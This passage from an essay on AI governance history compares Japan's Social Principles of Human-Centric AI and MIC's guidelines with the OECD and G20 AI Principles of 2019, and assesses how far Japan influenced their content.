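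Education seems to be better evidence of the Board's influence, because MIC's experts had no principle on it. The Board's report and the second principle both include understanding the strengths and limits of AI. But the Board's other educational issue, strengthening abilities that only humans have, is missing from the principle. Koichi Hori had called this advice out of date. The principle instead contains a demand that everyone learn AI, mathematics and data science, whether they study the humanities or the sciences. Ataka had proposed nearly the same in May, when he argued that everyone needed a grounding in mathematics and science whatever their specialism, and that practice with AI should start in primary and lower secondary school.

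The treatment of discrimination may also have a source outside government. The drafters distinguished statistical bias in data from bias due to social conditions and bias that users introduce on purpose, whereas the Board had worried mainly about discrimination based on personal profiles. Kitano told the first meeting that bias in training data, and the harm it could do to minorities, had been the most debated subject at the Partnership on AI, an international group founded by large technology companies.

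The point most likely to have come directly from the Board's work is a minor one in the fourth principle, that society must not depend on one type of AI or a few specific types. The last of the Board's twenty issues was about keeping AI technologies diverse. Its discussions included the question of what anyone could do if a fault appeared in a technology that a single company dominated, such as image recognition for self-driving cars. Neither of MIC's lists has a principle like this, although its experts wanted users to have a variety of choices in the market. Still, avoiding dependence on a single system is ordinary engineering advice, so the drafters could easily have thought of it themselves.

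### From questions to principles

The two documents also differ in form. The Board asked whether a conversational agent that passes for human violates human dignity, and whether such agents must always identify themselves. The Social Principles call for explanations of, among other things, when AI is in use. A recommendation like this is more useful to an official or a company than a question, because they can act on it.

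But the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI leave some questions open. They call for explanations "on a case-by-case basis", so a company still has to work out whether its agent must identify itself. The Board had asked how surveillance cameras could improve security while protecting privacy, and how people could keep some choice over what they disclose. The third principle calls for a balance between using and protecting personal data that takes account of culture and common understanding, but a city that wants to install cameras still has to find that balance itself.

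The main loss between the 2017 report and the 2019 principles was the report's cases. The ride-sharing example shows how a service meant to help poor people could leave some of them worse off, and a policymaker could use it to decide whether to subsidise taxis. The first principle's warning about people who are "information poor" or "technology poor" is easier to agree with, but it does not explain how the harm happens. The Board had also asked who should decide what a self-driving car should prioritise when it cannot avoid an accident. None of the seven principles addresses this question, and one sentence probably could not have answered it.

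## What the OECD and the G20 took up

By the time G20 leaders met in Osaka in June 2019, Japan had been promoting its ideas about AI abroad for three years, mostly through MIC. The Advisory Board had a separate, weaker connection to the OECD. The Social Principles came last, although Japan had meant them for the same audience.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD

In April 2016 the G7's information and communications ministers met in Takamatsu, where Japan's minister presented MIC's eight draft principles for AI developers. The Advisory Board first met at the end of May, so it cannot have contributed to them. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, MIC official Kentaro Kotsuki told the Review Council two years later that the presentation had led the G7 to take up AI. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Report 2022* also dates the active discussion at the G7 and the OECD from Takamatsu.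 Both accounts come from MIC, which made the presentation.

The Board discussed international cooperation on 18 October 2016. The Cabinet Office's minutes show that Yuko Harayama had just described Society 5.0 and the Board's work to science ministers from 23 countries. Harayama focused mainly on the OECD, because other governments cite its reports. The OECD was about to make digitalisation a central theme of its 2017–2018 programme, with a large part devoted to AI, starting with an AI forum in November. Harayama wanted to steer this work if possible.

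But MIC was better placed. Masaki Fukuda, a ministry official, told the Board that MIC was paying for the forum and hosting it jointly with the OECD. It was sending Susumu Hirano to present the findings of its first expert group in person, while Harayama was still negotiating to speak by video from Tokyo. Harayama acknowledged that MIC was Japan's contact for the OECD committee concerned and said the Board was joining in.

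Two members disagreed about what Japan needed to be heard. Yutaka Matsuo said that Japan could no longer debate how search engines should work, because it had lost that industry and become a mere user. Noriko Arai, a mathematician, replied by citing the "right to be forgotten", the European rule that lets people have some personal information removed from search results. Europeans had understood the weak points of the American companies' technology and made a demand that was costly to meet. Arai thought Japan could influence others in the same way, without first winning the market. Japan's later work at the OECD relied on a similar approach, since it had principles to offer but no dominant AI company.

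In September 2017 the G7's technology and industry ministers endorsed the vision of human-centric AI and agreed to develop it further. The OECD held an international conference on AI policy in October. Kotsuki told the Review Council that MIC had presented its draft guidelines for developers at G7 ministers' meetings and at a conference with the OECD. In November the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy began discussing a recommendation on AI principles, planned for 2019 or later. The OECD had been working towards its own principles for six months when the Review Council first met. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that adhere to them are expected to carry them out.

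### Who wrote the OECD text

According to the drafting history in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group, which met four times. The Japanese and OECD drafts developed at almost the same time.

| Date | Japan | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Review Council first meets | Committee agrees to form an expert group |
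| September 2018 | | Experts meet in Paris |
| October 2018 | Members debate an outline | |
| November 2018 | Members discuss a draft with three values | Experts meet again in Paris |
| December 2018 | Members agree on the values and headings | |
| January 2019 | | Experts meet at MIT in the United States |
| February 2019 | New Council meets to finish the text | Experts hold their last meeting, in Dubai |
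| March 2019 | Government adopts the Social Principles | Committee approves a final draft on 14–15 March |
| May 2019 | | OECD Council adopts the OECD AI Principles |

The adopted Social Principles therefore came too late for the expert group, but earlier drafts were ready in time, and Japan had people well placed to deliver them. The OECD's list of participants names two Japanese members, Osamu Sudoh and Hirano, who both sat on the Review Council at the time. Kotsuki also contributed. All three had worked on MIC's guidelines. None of the Advisory Board's twelve members is on the list.

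Sudoh and Hirano could also have brought ideas back to Japan from Paris. The experts first met in September, before the Review Council debated its outline, so similarities between the two texts do not show which influenced the other.

The two were also among 55 listed members, who included officials from the United States and the European Commission, trade unionists, and staff of Microsoft, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI. The chair was South Korean, and two subgroups, on the definition of AI and the life cycle of an AI system, had moderators from Mexico, Slovenia, the United States and France. The OECD's summary of the experts' paper says only that their work "informed" the draft recommendation, which the committee then developed in consultation with other OECD bodies. Japan's government could also have pressed its views at that stage, as could every other member government.

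### What Japan added at the G20

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its text. Three ministers from Japan's economy ministry, MIC and foreign ministry presided.

In an annex, *G20 AI Principles*, the G20 ministers (2019) reproduced the OECD's five principles and five recommendations to governments almost word for word, and acknowledged the source in a footnote. Their endorsement was weaker, though. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations. The recommendations cover research funding, data, regulation, jobs and international cooperation, and are the parts that would cost governments money or limit their choices.

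Japan's contribution is easier to find in the main statement. The *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019) opens its digital section under the heading "Human-centered Future Society". There, the ministers said they shared this notion, which Japan was promoting as Society 5.0. The statement explains Society 5.0 in nearly the same terms as Japan's 2016 science plan. The ministers also backed "data free flow with trust", the Japanese government's formula for letting data cross borders while protecting privacy and security. They called for "agile" regulation, including trials of new technology under relaxed rules.

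Three weeks later, the G20 (2019) repeated the reference to Society 5.0 in the *G20 Osaka Leaders' Declaration*. It also committed itself to a human-centred approach to AI and welcomed the AI principles, which it described as non-binding and "drawn from" the OECD's. The passages on AI in the two documents do not mention the Social Principles, which the host government had adopted less than three months earlier.

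The Japanese presidency may have had good reasons for this. The United States and the European members of the G20 had just agreed to the OECD text, and reopening it would have risked losing that agreement. Sudoh had given the Review Council a similar warning about the G20. With the OECD text, Japan could also get countries outside the OECD, such as China and India, to adopt principles. This was a diplomatic achievement, but it spread the OECD's wording instead of Japan's.

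G20 ministers reaffirmed the principles at an online meeting after Japan's presidency, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. They also collected examples of national policies and sorted them under headings from the five recommendations, so governments were using that part of the annex even though the G20 had only taken note of it.

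### The two sets of principles compared

The table pairs each item in the OECD text of 2019 with the nearest part of the Social Principles.

| OECD item | Closest part of the Social Principles | Detail in the OECD text |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Values of inclusion and sustainability | Extending human abilities, reducing inequality, protecting nature |
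| Human-centred values and fairness | Principles 1, 3 and 6 | Rule of law, human rights, labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Principle 6 | Knowing when one is dealing with AI; challenging its results |
| Robustness, security and safety | Principle 4 | Managing risk in each phase of a system's life |
| Accountability | Principle 6 | Responsibility according to role and context |
| Research and development | Principle 7 | Public investment, open datasets |
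| Digital ecosystem | Principle 7; AI-Ready Society | Safe ways of sharing data |
| Policy environment | Principles 5 and 7 | Controlled trials; rules that encourage innovation and competition |
| Skills and jobs | Principle 2 | Training, support for displaced workers |
| International cooperation | Principle 7; call for a consensus | Shared technical standards |

Every OECD item has some counterpart in the Social Principles, but the headings make the two texts look more alike than they are. The OECD's five principles mainly address "AI actors", the organisations and people who develop, deploy or operate AI, while the Social Principles mainly address government. The OECD's five principles therefore serve the same purpose as MIC's guidelines for developers and users, and its five recommendations to governments are closer in purpose to the Social Principles.

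The OECD text also overlaps with MIC's nine principles of 2017: collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. It names transparency, safety, security, privacy and accountability, and its safeguard of a "capacity for human determination" resembles controllability. If Sudoh and Hirano influenced the wording, they more likely drew on MIC's finished guidelines than on a Japanese draft that was still changing every month.

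Fair competition is the clearest case of a Japanese principle with no counterpart at the OECD. One of the OECD's recommendations is that governments adapt their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI", and the preamble lists competition among the matters that AI may affect. These passages give general support to competitive markets, whereas the fifth Japanese principle is a warning about the abuse of dominance. American companies were the obvious target of such a warning, and it would have been hard to agree on in an expert group that included three American government officials.

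The OECD text also has no counterpart to the fourth principle's advice against depending on a few types of AI, although this is the point most likely to have come from the Advisory Board. It does not include the AI-Ready Society or the demand that everyone learn mathematics and data science. It mentions autonomy, but not over-dependence or the use of AI to manipulate people's decisions.

The OECD text is stronger on work than the Social Principles. It calls on governments to use social dialogue to secure a "fair transition" for workers, with training throughout their careers and help for people who lose their jobs. None of the seven Japanese principles is mainly about jobs, a gap that Arisa Ema had pointed out in the October outline. The Advisory Board's report, which covers retraining and a safety net, is closer to the OECD text, but the more likely source of the OECD provisions is the trade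 unions, which had two members in the expert group.

The OECD also went further than the Japanese principles by saying that people harmed by an AI system's decision should be able to challenge it, using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The sixth Japanese principle provides for explanations but not for challenges.

In October 2016, Arai had made the related argument to the Advisory Board that teaching people about AI would not help much unless they could first find out where it was in use. Most AI reaches the public inside another company's product, so a patient cannot tell whether a diagnosis came partly from a machine. Under the OECD text, AI actors should both foster a general understanding of AI and make people aware when they are interacting with it. This closely matches Arai's point, but no Board member took part in the drafting, and the privacy and consumer campaigners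 who did had good reason to ask for the same thing.

### Japanese influence or a common stock

The case for Japanese influence is strongest at the start. MIC brought AI principles to the G7 before most governments had any, then paid for the forum that comes first in the OECD's own account of its work on AI. Because MIC funded that forum and sent a speaker with ready-made principles, it had a good chance of affecting what the OECD did next.

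It is harder to show that the wording originated in Japan. By October 2016 Harayama had already noticed that debates in the United States and Europe were converging on the issues the Board was discussing. The White House had published a report on AI the week before, after five public workshops. Shoko Suzuki, another Board member, remarked that President Obama had just made "transparency" a talking point by using the word in an interview. MIC's draft had included transparency since April, but the overlap shows how quickly such terms came into common use.

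Many other proposals for AI were in circulation by May 2018. The secretariat's survey for the Review Council covered the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others had drawn up in the United States, and the work of the Partnership on AI and the engineers' association IEEE. It also covered the European Commission's discussion of ethical principles, the French AI strategy and a code proposed by a House of Lords committee in Britain. IEEE, the Commission and the French government all had people in the OECD's expert group. European observers saw the G20's decision as part of this wider movement. Agence Europe's *G20 countries support digital framework focused on people* presented the ministers in Tsukuba as following the example of the European Union and the OECD, and did not give Japan special credit in its opening lines.

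The most distinctive Japanese ideas, which are a better test of influence than the shared ones, did not get into the OECD text. Sudoh and Hirano may still have strengthened points that others also supported, such as human-centred values. On this evidence, Japan helped to put AI principles on the international agenda and later to spread them through the G20, but had only a modest effect on their content. Most of that influence went through MIC. The Advisory Board had a voice at the 2016 forum, but there is little sign of its involvement after that.

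### The Social Principles since 2019

The Social Principles have mattered more in Japan than abroad. The Conference toward AI Network Society reported in 2021 that many developers and service providers had used them, along with MIC's guidelines, to write their own rules. The Cabinet Office reconvened the Council for three meetings between December 2020 and May 2021, where members discussed the future of AI regulation. In its June 2021 AI strategy, the government presented the seven principles as the framework for an AI-Ready Society and promised to consider implementing them through regulation, standards, guidelines and audits, a wider range of tools than Sudoh had been willing to discuss in December 2018.

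MIC's draft guidelines for developers still received international recognition. The Global Partnership on AI, a body of governments and experts founded in 2020, named them among thirty promising projects on responsible AI.

In June 2022 the Cabinet approved a digital society programme that again based the move to an AI-Ready Society on the seven principles and also applied them to the government's own use of AI. Two years later MIC and the economy ministry published the AI Guidelines for Business, which take the three values of the Social Principles as the starting point for more detailed advice to companies.

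The OECD updated its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) with a new definition of an AI system in November 2023 and a broader revision in May 2024, both partly in response to generative AI. Under the revised text, AI actors should address misinformation that AI amplifies, as well as intentional and unintentional misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. These changes bring the OECD closer to the Advisory Board's earlier concern about AI that steers people's beliefs and to MIC's earlier principle of controllability. But generative AI had made both problems obvious everywhere by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Japanese influence.

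The Social Principles formally remain official policy. The Cabinet Office's entry for them in the OECD's online database of AI policies lists them as active and non-binding. Japan's national contact point added the entry in July 2025, and an OECD analyst updated it that December. Japan had passed its AI Promotion Act earlier in 2025, so the government still considered the principles current policy after it had a law on AI. The entry is weak evidence that the principles are used, however, because officials could keep them on the list without consulting them when they write plans and guidelines under the Act.
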